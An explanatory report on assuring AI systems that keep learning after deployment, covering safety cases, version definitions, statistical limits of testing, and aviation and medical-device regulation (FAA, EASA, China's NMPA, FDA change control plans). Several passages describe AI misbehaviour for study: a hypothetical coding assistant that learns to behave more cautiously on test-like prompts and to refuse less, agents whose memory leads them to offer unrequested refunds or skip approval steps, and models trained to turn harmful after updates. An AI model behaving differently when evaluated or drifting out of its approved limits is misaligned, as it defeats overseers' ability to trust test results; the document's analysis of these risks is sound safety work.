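# Assurance of continually learning and adaptive AI systems

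## What can change after deployment and what an assessment covers

Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power set out that argument and evidence in a document called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are true-or-false statements about the system, such as that a chatbot cannot give useful help with a cyberattack. Evidence is material such as test results or field data, and arguments explain why it supports the claims.

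An assessment covers one particular system in one particular use. An AI system that keeps learning after release can become a different system while the assessment document stays the same. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the standard that sets the field's vocabulary, defines terms such as "claim" and "assurance case", but it is little help here because it excludes services operated and managed on an ongoing basis.

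The assessed version is the exact state of the system's weights, memory, tools, instructions and settings when assessors gathered their evidence. Not everyone would include all of these, and the disagreement matters. An update is one step from one version to the next, whether people or the system itself makes it. Adaptation is any lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that results from its experience in use.

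### The fixed version

Developers of large language models usually train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs), evaluate it and then deploy it. Fazl Barez argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that people tend to overlook the freeze, although the rest depends on it. Because the weights are frozen, users get the same model that evaluators tested. A government institute can test a model and write a report that stays accurate for as long as that model remains in service. Developers still collect feedback and train a successor, but they do this away from users and can evaluate the successor before releasing it. A model that changes only through a deliberate release is called a locked model.

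Barez contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift a little whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Updating a model's weights from live data while the system is in service is usually called online learning. It is one form of continual learning, in which a system learns from a stream of new data and is meant to keep its earlier abilities. Before release, evaluators found that CodeBot refused to write malware and had only limited skill at exploiting known software flaws.

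Six months later both findings may be out of date. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it has become better at exploiting them. Users have objected to refusals by explaining, often truthfully, that they test systems for a living. If the learning favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it refuses less even though nobody has attacked it. It may also come to respond more cautiously to the formal phrasing typical of safety tests, and then a test measures only how CodeBot behaves in tests. Running the evaluation continuously does not obviously fix this, because the test questions become part of the data CodeBot learns from.

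These are thought experiments. Barez himself wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. But the fixed-version assumption can fail even without learning. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build applications on another company's model, which that company can change without asking them. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes.

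### Four parts that can change

Weights are only one of the places where experience can leave a trace. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, study agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, and write an agent's state as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the underlying model, mem its memory, T its tools and W its workflow: the order of steps, the division of labour and the points where someone must approve. When the agent finishes a task it has produced a trajectory τ, the record of situations and actions, and it receives feedback r from its surroundings or from its own critique. An update function then produces the next state:

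θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The function may alter one part or all four, and it runs again after the next task.

Suppose a customer-service agent settles a complaint with a refund and the customer leaves five stars. The agent records in its memory that refunds please customers, and it saves the script it wrote to issue the refund as a new tool. If the feedback also counts speed, the workflow may lose the approval step that delayed the refund. If the developer later trains the model on successful conversations, the weights shift towards offering refunds. Shao and colleagues use the memory part of this example as an illustration, in which the agent ends up offering refunds that nobody asked for.

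*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 700 papers, models the function f as three steps. First, a mechanism proposes candidate changes. A selection policy then picks one or none, using a score for usefulness and a check on whether the change is authorised. The last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the change. A high score shows that something worked once, but not that the agent has permission to do the same for every customer.

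The four parts differ a good deal in how fast they change and how easy they are to inspect and restore.

**Weights** change slowest in today's products because providers mostly alter them through releases, though online learning could alter them after every interaction. They are also the hardest part to inspect. Developers can't tell what a model has just learned by reading its weights, so they have to test its behaviour. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore it to remove a bad lesson, but this also removes everything else the model has learned since. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares removing only the bad lesson to brain surgery, and Barez says that no reliable method exists for doing it.

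**Memory** can change at every turn of a conversation. It is usually text, so a person can read it, but reading an entry does not always reveal how it will affect the agent's behavior. Chen and colleagues report that when an agent condenses its notes, it can keep a statement but lose its source, and then it can no longer tell a standing instruction from something it saw on a web page. Deleting an entry is easy, and *ChronoMem* (2026) adds version control and rollback to agent memory, like those programmers use for code. But deleting a bad memory leaves in force any skill, workflow rule or shared file the agent has already derived from it.

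**Tools** change whenever an agent saves a new script it has written or takes one from a public repository, which may happen several times a day or not for weeks. A tool is code, so engineers can read it, scan it and run it in isolation before the agent uses it. Tracing what a tool was derived from is harder. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent imitated a planted skill, saved the imitation under a new name and retrieved it for later tasks. Removing the original would not have removed the copy. Deleting a tool also does not recall the messages it sent or reverse the payments it made.

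**Workflow** changes in bursts when a system searches for a better arrangement. AFlow, a program that Shao and colleagues tested, represents the workflow as code, runs variants and keeps those that do well. Because the workflow is code, a person can compare the old and new versions line by line and easily restore the old one. Restoring it does not remove what the new version has already written into tickets, calendars and databases, which other people and agents may be relying on.

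Inspection has a further limit in all these cases, because the same text can have a larger or smaller effect depending on where it is stored. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page it is a stranger's remark, in long-term memory it is a preference, and in the template for a tool's instructions it can determine what the agent buys. A filter that looks for harmful text would find nothing in any of these places, because the wording is harmless.

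### When the inputs move and the system does not

A system's failure rate can also rise when none of the four parts changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that built its safety record in autumn and winter and then drives in spring and summer. Its exposure to hazards changes with the conditions, so the winter miles do not necessarily represent the summer ones. This is data drift, a change over time in the data a system encounters, as distinct from behavioural drift, which is a change in how the system responds.

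It matters whether the system or its inputs have changed, because rolling the system back does not reverse a change in the inputs. A rising number of failures does not show which has changed, but a developer who kept the assessed version can find out by running it on the new inputs and running the current version on the old ones. The inputs have changed if the assessed version now fails too, and the system has changed if the current version fails on old inputs that the assessed version handled correctly.

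A learning system's behaviour can change the data it learns from, which can then change its behaviour again. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026) that a system's outputs affect what users type next, and that an agent partly chooses its own inputs when it decides which tool to call.

### What three thousand clean trials show

Suppose assessors run 3,000 independent trials of a system and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the assessors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning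 therapies* recommends the full formula for small clinical studies in which no patient comes to harm, and the formula also works at other levels of confidence. At 99%, the same trials support a bound of about 0.15%.

The result holds for inputs like those in the trials. It also presumes that all 3,000 trials tested the same system.

If the system instead updates itself after every hundred trials, the 3,000 failure-free trials are spread over thirty versions. Only a hundred of them tested the thirtieth version, which is now in service, and they support a bound of only about 3% on its failure rate, thirty times weaker than if the system had not changed. Pooling all the trials gives a bound of about 0.1%, but only on the average failure rate of the thirty versions. The first twenty-nine could be flawless and the thirtieth could fail almost 3% of the time, since a version that bad would still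 get through a hundred trials without a failure about once in twenty attempts. The next update will produce a thirty-first version that has had no trials.

People who assess self-driving cars have worried for years about whether test results still apply after the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same version of the software that the claim concerns. It says data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain those components well enough to say what carried over.

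Some evidence about one version of a system can be carried over to the next, but the new version may still need extensive testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works through a case in which version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessors are 80% confident that version B is at least as safe as A. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, that B is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, B must itself drive another 69 million miles without a fatality. A's record counts for B only if B is at least as safe, and the assessors have left a 20% chance that it is not. Their 80% confidence is too low to support a claim at 95%, so B's own miles must make up the difference. If they had been certain that B was no less safe, A's miles would have counted in full.

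Evidence about one version of a system does not by itself support claims about the next. Applying it to the new version requires separate evidence that the new version is no worse than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* uses the same "no worse than" assumption in its method for changed conditions.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs before release, however extensive, cannot guarantee that it will behave well after its weights are updated. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question but differ internally, so that the same training step leaves one well behaved and makes the other misbehave. Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained language models to be of the second kind. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the theorem does not show that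 bad updates are likely.

### Does memory belong to the assessed version?

If evidence holds only for the version tested, it matters what counts as a version. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez separates continual learning from memory and from retrieval, in which a system looks things up in a store of documents. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up, and its weights have not changed. He makes this distinction because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

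Four months later, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, drew the line elsewhere. They distinguish three levels of continual learning: accumulating information within one conversation, writing to a store that lasts across conversations, and changing the system's own parameters. They describe the system after turn t of session s by an internal state z(s,t), which includes past exchanges, memories and weights. A system is frozen only if this state never changes from its starting value, so that the same question always produces the same distribution of answers. By that test almost no chatbot in use today is frozen, because an ordinary chatbot's answers depend on what the user said earlier in the conversation.

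Chen and colleagues take a position in between. They treat a fixed collection of documents that a system only consults as a related but separate topic. They cover systems in which the agent itself writes, revises or selects the stored material.

The wider definitions better describe what an assessment has to cover. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after it had accumulated a memory, even though its weights had not changed. An assessor who counted only weights would have called it the same version before and after. Barez's contrast is still useful for describing how hard a change is to undo, but it is less sharp than it first appears because skills and rules derived from a memory can remain after the memory is deleted.

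The wider definitions cost more to apply:

| What counts as the version | When the version number changes | What the records must hold | When reassessment falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | With each new set of weights | The weights and the data behind each change | When the weights change |
| Weights and everything the system stores for itself | With each saved memory, tool or workflow rule, separately for each user | Every write, its source and whatever derives from it | When the stored state has changed by more than some agreed amount |
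| Anything that carries experience forward, including the current conversation | With every turn | The full history of each session | Too often to follow step by step |

The narrow definition works well only while the weights are fixed. Once they change during use, Barez asks whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. The widest definition is hard to apply because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues accept, nobody can test a general-purpose system after every step when it adapts separately to each user. They propose that evaluators instead study trajectories by letting copies of the system learn in a controlled setting, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to forecast how a deployed copy will change. The duty to reassess would then depend on a forecast, and they warn that small differences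 in experience may grow until forecasts fail.

Current practice falls short of even the narrow definition. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only two publish a list of the exact model each general name currently points to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten releases. Seven of the nine publish safety measurements, and none gives an outsider a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same result for thirteen developers and hosting companies. Such a check seems technically feasible, because Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that labels every deployment with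 a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that nothing has changed.

The paper also proposes rules for when a change should create a duty. A large enough shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. The provider would also have to disclose, within a set time, a change to a component such as the standing instructions, a safety filter, the retrieval system or access to tools. The paper offers its thresholds only as illustrations. Its list of components does not mention memory that a system writes for itself, but the tests of behaviour could still detect the effects of that memory if testers run them with a user's accumulated memory loaded rather than on a fresh copy.

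## The view that only frozen versions should be assessed and used

If test results hold only for the version tested, the simplest way to keep them valid is to stop the system from changing. On this view, a developer may train a model however it likes before release but must lock it once it enters service. Any later improvement goes into a new version, which the developer assesses before anyone relies on it. Aviation and medical regulators in several jurisdictions work roughly this way.

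Locking an agent's weights would not be enough, because a growing memory can also change its behaviour, as it did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. To be consistent, the view must therefore also require fixing the memory, tools and workflow, or erasing what the agent wrote during one task before it starts the next. Regulators have mostly considered simpler systems, such as models that recognise objects in images, whose behaviour depends almost entirely on their weights.

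### What a fixed version makes possible

If a model is locked, an assessor who doubts the developer's result can repeat the test by loading the same weights, feeding in the same inputs and comparing the answers. Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), requires manufacturers to lock a device's algorithm so that identical inputs produce the same results.

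Fixed weights alone do not quite guarantee that. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out in comparing AI with conventional aviation software. Testers can switch the randomness off, or ask the question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Either way, the odds of a bad answer stay constant, which is all that the calculation from 3,000 clean trials requires.

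Reproducing a model is much harder than reproducing its answers. Liu and Yu note that the same data, code and algorithm can yield a different model on a second run, because training is partly random. To recover the version of a learning system that was running on a particular day, an operator would need to have saved a copy, since retraining from a log of what the system had seen might not reproduce it.

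This matters most after an accident. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants AI systems in aviation to record data, both for routine safety monitoring and to help investigators work out what went wrong. With a frozen model, investigators can replay the recorded inputs through the version in use at the time and see whether it fails again. Their findings also apply to every other aircraft carrying that version. If each aircraft had kept learning from its own flights, each would have a different model, and a fault in one would only be a reason to inspect the others.

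The developer of a learning system could answer that it saves a copy after every update. This removes much of the argument from traceability, because investigators could then identify exactly which version was running. But even with a saved copy, nobody would have assessed that version before it ran.

Freezing a system also does not let engineers trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, as they normally do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that machine learning prevents this kind of tracing. A neural network may contain thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and engineers cannot connect any of them to a higher-level requirement. Investigators may therefore reproduce a failure perfectly and still not know why it happened.

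The argument from responsibility is perhaps the one regulators care about most. The FAA asks people not to call an AI system a copilot, because the term obscures who is responsible for its failures. It holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. A frozen version suits this arrangement because somebody chose the training data, accepted the test results and approved the release. By contrast, CodeBot, Barez's imaginary coding assistant, learns from its users. Its developer would still be answerable for building it that way, but no one decided that CodeBot should refuse less, so an investigator would have no such decision to examine.

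### Aviation: "learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA divides AI systems into "learned" and "learning" AI. Learned AI is static in operation. The designer trains it beforehand, and it goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI continues to adapt in the operating environment. The FAA avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. The agency is concerned with whether the designer directly controls the algorithm.

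Learned AI can still benefit from experience. A manufacturer may record data in flight, train the model further on the ground and send out an updated version, if the new version also goes through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update the model, and it wants the methods for assuring revisions to be proportionate to the risk.

For learning AI, the FAA reasons that nobody can qualify every version, so "the safety assurance strategy will need to address the learning itself". It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification, but it has not tried to write them. In July 2024 the agency called the problem a lower priority and expected it to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, while methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be ready in three to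 five years. The FAA has postponed the problem, but it has not concluded that a learning system could never be safe enough to fly.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, likewise covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and leaves out online learning. The paper is early guidance and is not legally binding. EASA does not regard freezing as sufficient. It said it would at first accept no machine-learning components, even frozen ones, at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft.

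In November 2025 the agency proposed turning its approach into formal specifications, in NPA 2025-07. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal still excludes online learning, as well as systems with the potential for catastrophic failure, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone pilots. The consultation ran until 10 February 2026. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to the separate branches of aviation. EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal when it briefed Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

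EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and extends to advanced automation that may run with no human present. The announcement does not mention online learning. Adding reinforcement learning does not imply a change of policy, because a manufacturer can train a model this way in a simulator and then freeze it before the first flight.

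SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard to support these rules. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The FAA's list of milestones describes it as a standard for learned AI. A draft was in open consultation in 2025, according to the references of *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reports that, as of June 2026, the target for completion was December 2026.

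*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) shows how much the standard's approach depends on a fixed model. Engineers first train and verify a model on the ground. They then write an exact description of its mathematical operations and use it to build the software and hardware that will run on the aircraft. The description leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which control how a model changes in training and what it trains towards. Finally, the engineers must demonstrate that the aircraft carries an exact replica of the trained model. If it does, the evidence gathered on the ground applies in the air. Any weight update in flight would mean that the model was no longer an exact replica.

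Leaving online learning out of scope does not ban it, but the difference is small for a manufacturer that needs approval before it can sell anything. The manufacturer would have to invent a method of demonstrating safety and then persuade the regulator to accept it.

### Medicines: the EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's draft rules for medicine factories come closer to an outright ban on models that learn continuously. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22, on AI, to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and would allow only static models, which do not adapt to new data during use.

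The draft also requires the model to be deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs, a condition the aviation texts handle less directly. This rules out models whose outputs vary randomly, and the draft also excludes large language models from critical applications. A company would place a tested model under change control and configuration control before using it, watch for unauthorised changes, and justify in writing any decision not to retest after a change. The Commission took comments on the consultation draft until 7 October 2025, and the final text may differ.

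### China's medical device rules

China has the most explicit rules on changing a locked model. The NMPA's 2022 guideline requires the developer of a self-learning algorithm to define what the algorithm learns and how, and then to lock it with technical measures once the device is on the market. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic updates are prohibited unless the manufacturer resubmits the change and the regulator approves it.

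Liu and Yu describe how the NMPA classifies changes. An algorithm-driven change alters the algorithm itself, and the regulator normally treats these changes as major, which means a new submission. A data-driven change comes from adding training data. It is major if the new version's performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the change within its own quality management system.

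The rule refers to a difference, so a significant improvement needs a new submission just as a decline does. The comparison is with the last registered version, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a new submission by dividing a large change into small steps.

Statistical significance is an awkward threshold, though, because it depends on how many patients the manufacturer tests. Suppose the registered version found 180 of 200 tumours (90%) and the retrained version finds 172 of 200 (86%) in a different group of patients. By the usual 5% standard this difference is not significant, so the change would count as minor. With 2,000 patients in each group, the same four-point drop would be clearly significant and the change would count as major. Manufacturers would therefore have an incentive to run smaller studies to avoid the heavier procedure. A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum sample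 size, or by asking the manufacturer to show that any loss is smaller than a fixed margin.

Liu and Yu conclude that online learning would very probably produce major changes. A device that learned every day could then need a new regulatory submission almost every day, so the change rules have much the same effect as the prohibition.

Liu and Yu concede that direct, quantitative evidence that these rules make patients safer is limited. They point to the large gap between the number of published medical AI studies and the small number of approved products, and suggest that review is screening out weak systems. That is possible, but most academic studies would not have led to products under any regulator. The traceability that the rules demand is also hard to check from outside. When Liu and Yu compared the published review summary for one approved breast ultrasound product with their seven-item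 checklist, it covered every item except traceability.

### Tay

People who argue for frozen versions often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Two days later, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked a vulnerability that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack.

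Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft's public explanation did not make clear how Tay learned. In many of the worst posts, Tay was repeating a message because a user had told it to. Other offensive replies came without such an instruction. Tay may have been updating its weights from live conversations, storing and reusing users' phrases, or drawing on offensive material in its original training data.

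Freezing the weights would have prevented the first of these possibilities, and freezing the memory as well would have prevented the second. But a completely frozen Tay would still have repeated whatever users told it to, and any offensive training data would have been there from launch. Microsoft could have distinguished between these explanations by running the launch version on the messages from Tay's final hours, but it does not mention such a test in its public account. Tay shows that the public can push a chatbot into unacceptable behaviour faster than its developer can respond, but it is much weaker evidence that learning in service caused that behaviour.

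### The objection that freezing prevents correction

A frozen system cannot learn from its mistakes in service. If a diagnostic device misses a certain kind of tumour, the frozen version will go on missing it in every hospital that uses it, however often doctors correct it. Freezing also does not stop data drift, which can make the model perform worse.

Supporters reply that planned releases can supply the correction, as the FAA's approach to learned AI already allows. If the fault is urgent, the designer can restrict the system's use or withdraw it in the meantime. Sending the doctors' hundred corrections through the developer also lets someone check whether they were right before every hospital receives them.

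The strength of this reply depends mostly on how long assessment takes. If assessing a release takes two weeks, a known fault stays in service for two weeks, which many users could manage with a warning and a workaround. If it takes a year, the locked version may do more harm than a cautious form of learning would. The Chinese rules can lengthen the wait for large corrections, because a significant improvement has to go back to the regulator.

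Releases are also a poor substitute when the purpose is to adapt to one person or machine. An update that improves a model on average does not fit a device to a particular patient, and a developer could not realistically assess a separate release for each patient. Someone who holds the strict view must either accept that these uses will go without adaptation for now or allow it in some restricted form.

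Ordinary corrections need not take so long. Liu and Yu contrast the NMPA's approach with that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets manufacturers agree certain changes with it before making them.

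## The view that regulators should approve planned changes in advance

A company applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it expects to make later and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as each one passes its tests.

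Supporters of this approach agree with the strict view that nobody should rely on an untested version, but disagree with it about what the regulator has to approve. Under a plan, the regulator approves a method for making and testing new versions. The manufacturer then runs the tests and decides whether a version has passed, and the regulator does not review the results before patients are exposed to it.

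### From a discussion paper to a statute

US device law is based on the assumption that a device will stay much the same after review, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which involves a fuller review, and new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. Under all three routes, a significant change to a device generally required another submission.

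The FDA introduced the idea of a change control plan for AI software in a discussion paper in April 2019 and returned to it in an action plan in January 2021. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement does not need one if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA can set performance requirements for such changes and can require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Officials pointed out in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the section covers every type of device, so a plan need not involve AI.

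The FDA published draft guidance specific to AI in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In August 2025, the agency replaced it with a new edition under the same title (2025), which keeps the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission.

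The guidance is not binding and no manufacturer has to submit a plan, but a company with an authorised plan has to follow it. The FDA warned in the 2024 edition that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

### The three parts of a plan

In the webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time and comes packaged with an imaging drug. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to make the system faster.

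The description of modifications states what may change. Here the manufacturer may speed up detection if sensitivity (the share of real cases that the system flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it does not flag) stay above set levels. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. It generally accepts retraining on more data of the same type, new sources of input such as another maker's scanner, and tailoring the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. None of these may alter the device's intended use.

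The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers data handling, retraining and what triggers it, performance evaluation, and how updates reach users. The FDA wants developers to have no access to the test data while they work on the model, and wants those data to come mostly from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which makes it harder for small losses in performance to build up over repeated approvals.

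If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the version back. However, Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a release, and that the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, say, a file was corrupted, but a second attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. The protection therefore depends on how honestly the manufacturer investigates the cause.

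The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. Suppose one change lets the imaging system accept pictures from an older camera and another speeds it up by processing less detail. Each might be harmless alone but might, combined with the other, cause the system to miss small cancers.

In the FDA's example, retraining made image processing 20% faster, and accuracy remained statistically equivalent to that of the original, so the manufacturer could release the new version without another submission. The manufacturer then wanted to use the system with a different dose of the drug. This change needed a new submission because the plan did not mention doses.

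The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. Confidence in the new version therefore depends heavily on how well the company runs its quality system. The FDA must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality rules, and in some circumstances it can also refuse one under 510(k).

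### Automatic updates, local versions and labels

The FDA's December 2024 guidance covers devices whose software changes the model automatically, without human review, which the agency calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider plans for such devices, but it does not give general permission for them. It acknowledges that these plans are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may do. Each manufacturer is expected to discuss with the agency how wide those limits can be.

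A plan must also state whether an update will be the same everywhere or will differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify any local changes. For example, a hospital might treat much older patients than the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Local versions are hard to test because there are fewer patients to test each one on. Suppose a hospital has twenty confirmed cases of a disease and its adapted version finds eighteen. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Pooling results from many hospitals would again give only the average performance across versions.

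Labels have to state that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the FDA recommends adding what changed, how well the device now performs and what data the manufacturer used. The label should describe the version the user has, including any local changes, and should leave out planned changes not yet made. If the device carries a unique identifier, each new version needs a new one. These rules suit a product with a few releases a year, but it is difficult to see how a manufacturer would apply them to a device that changed after every patient.

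A manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol and met its performance criteria. It then records the change and goes ahead. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they will usually require a submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related ones. When scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical lung biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update made under that plan. At least one author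 is affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

Version 1 used only a chest CT scan. The plan let the company add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). Version 2 combines the outputs of the two models. If the extra information is missing, it falls back on version 1. The company trained the new model on the same group of patients it had used to develop version 1.

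The plan set several conditions for release. Version 2 had to meet the same overall targets as the original device, for which the paper uses thresholds of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the company could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more on either measure. Finally, the company had to check for worse performance in subgroups of patients.

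The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, whose results had supported the authorisation of version 1. None of these patients had been in the training data. A panel of specialists had diagnosed each patient, with surgical tissue available for 95% of them, and found the disease in 83. The paper treats the 137 patients with thin-slice scans as the most clinically relevant, because Fibresolve is meant for scans of that quality.

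| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Specificity rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Both intervals exclude a ten-point loss by a wide margin, so version 2 passed.

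This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm and weak evidence that it helped. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in nine, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the improvement is not statistically significant. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lungs still worked well, so the extra information did not improve detection in the patients whose disease is hardest to find.

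The ten-point margin is generous for a test that starts from a sensitivity of 41%. A version with a true sensitivity of 32% would be inside the margin and above the 30% threshold, but would miss more than a fifth of the cases that version 1 catches. A study of 83 cases would often fail to show that such a version was acceptable, but a larger study would be more likely to do so. Version 2 did much better than the plan required, but the next update might not.

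Testing both versions on the same 300 patients ensures that any difference in results comes from the software. However, the comparison cannot show how version 2 performs on anyone else, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent validation. The source collection dates from 2005 to 2018, so the test also cannot show whether patients or scanners have changed since. Each further reuse would make the test less informative, because developers learn which patients their model gets wrong and may unintentionally design the next version around them. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they plan to use test data more than once.

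Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that plans like this one bring improvements to patients far sooner than a new submission would. That is plausible, but this case does not show how much time the plan saved. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, and the comparison with version 2 appeared in July 2026.

### How many devices have plans

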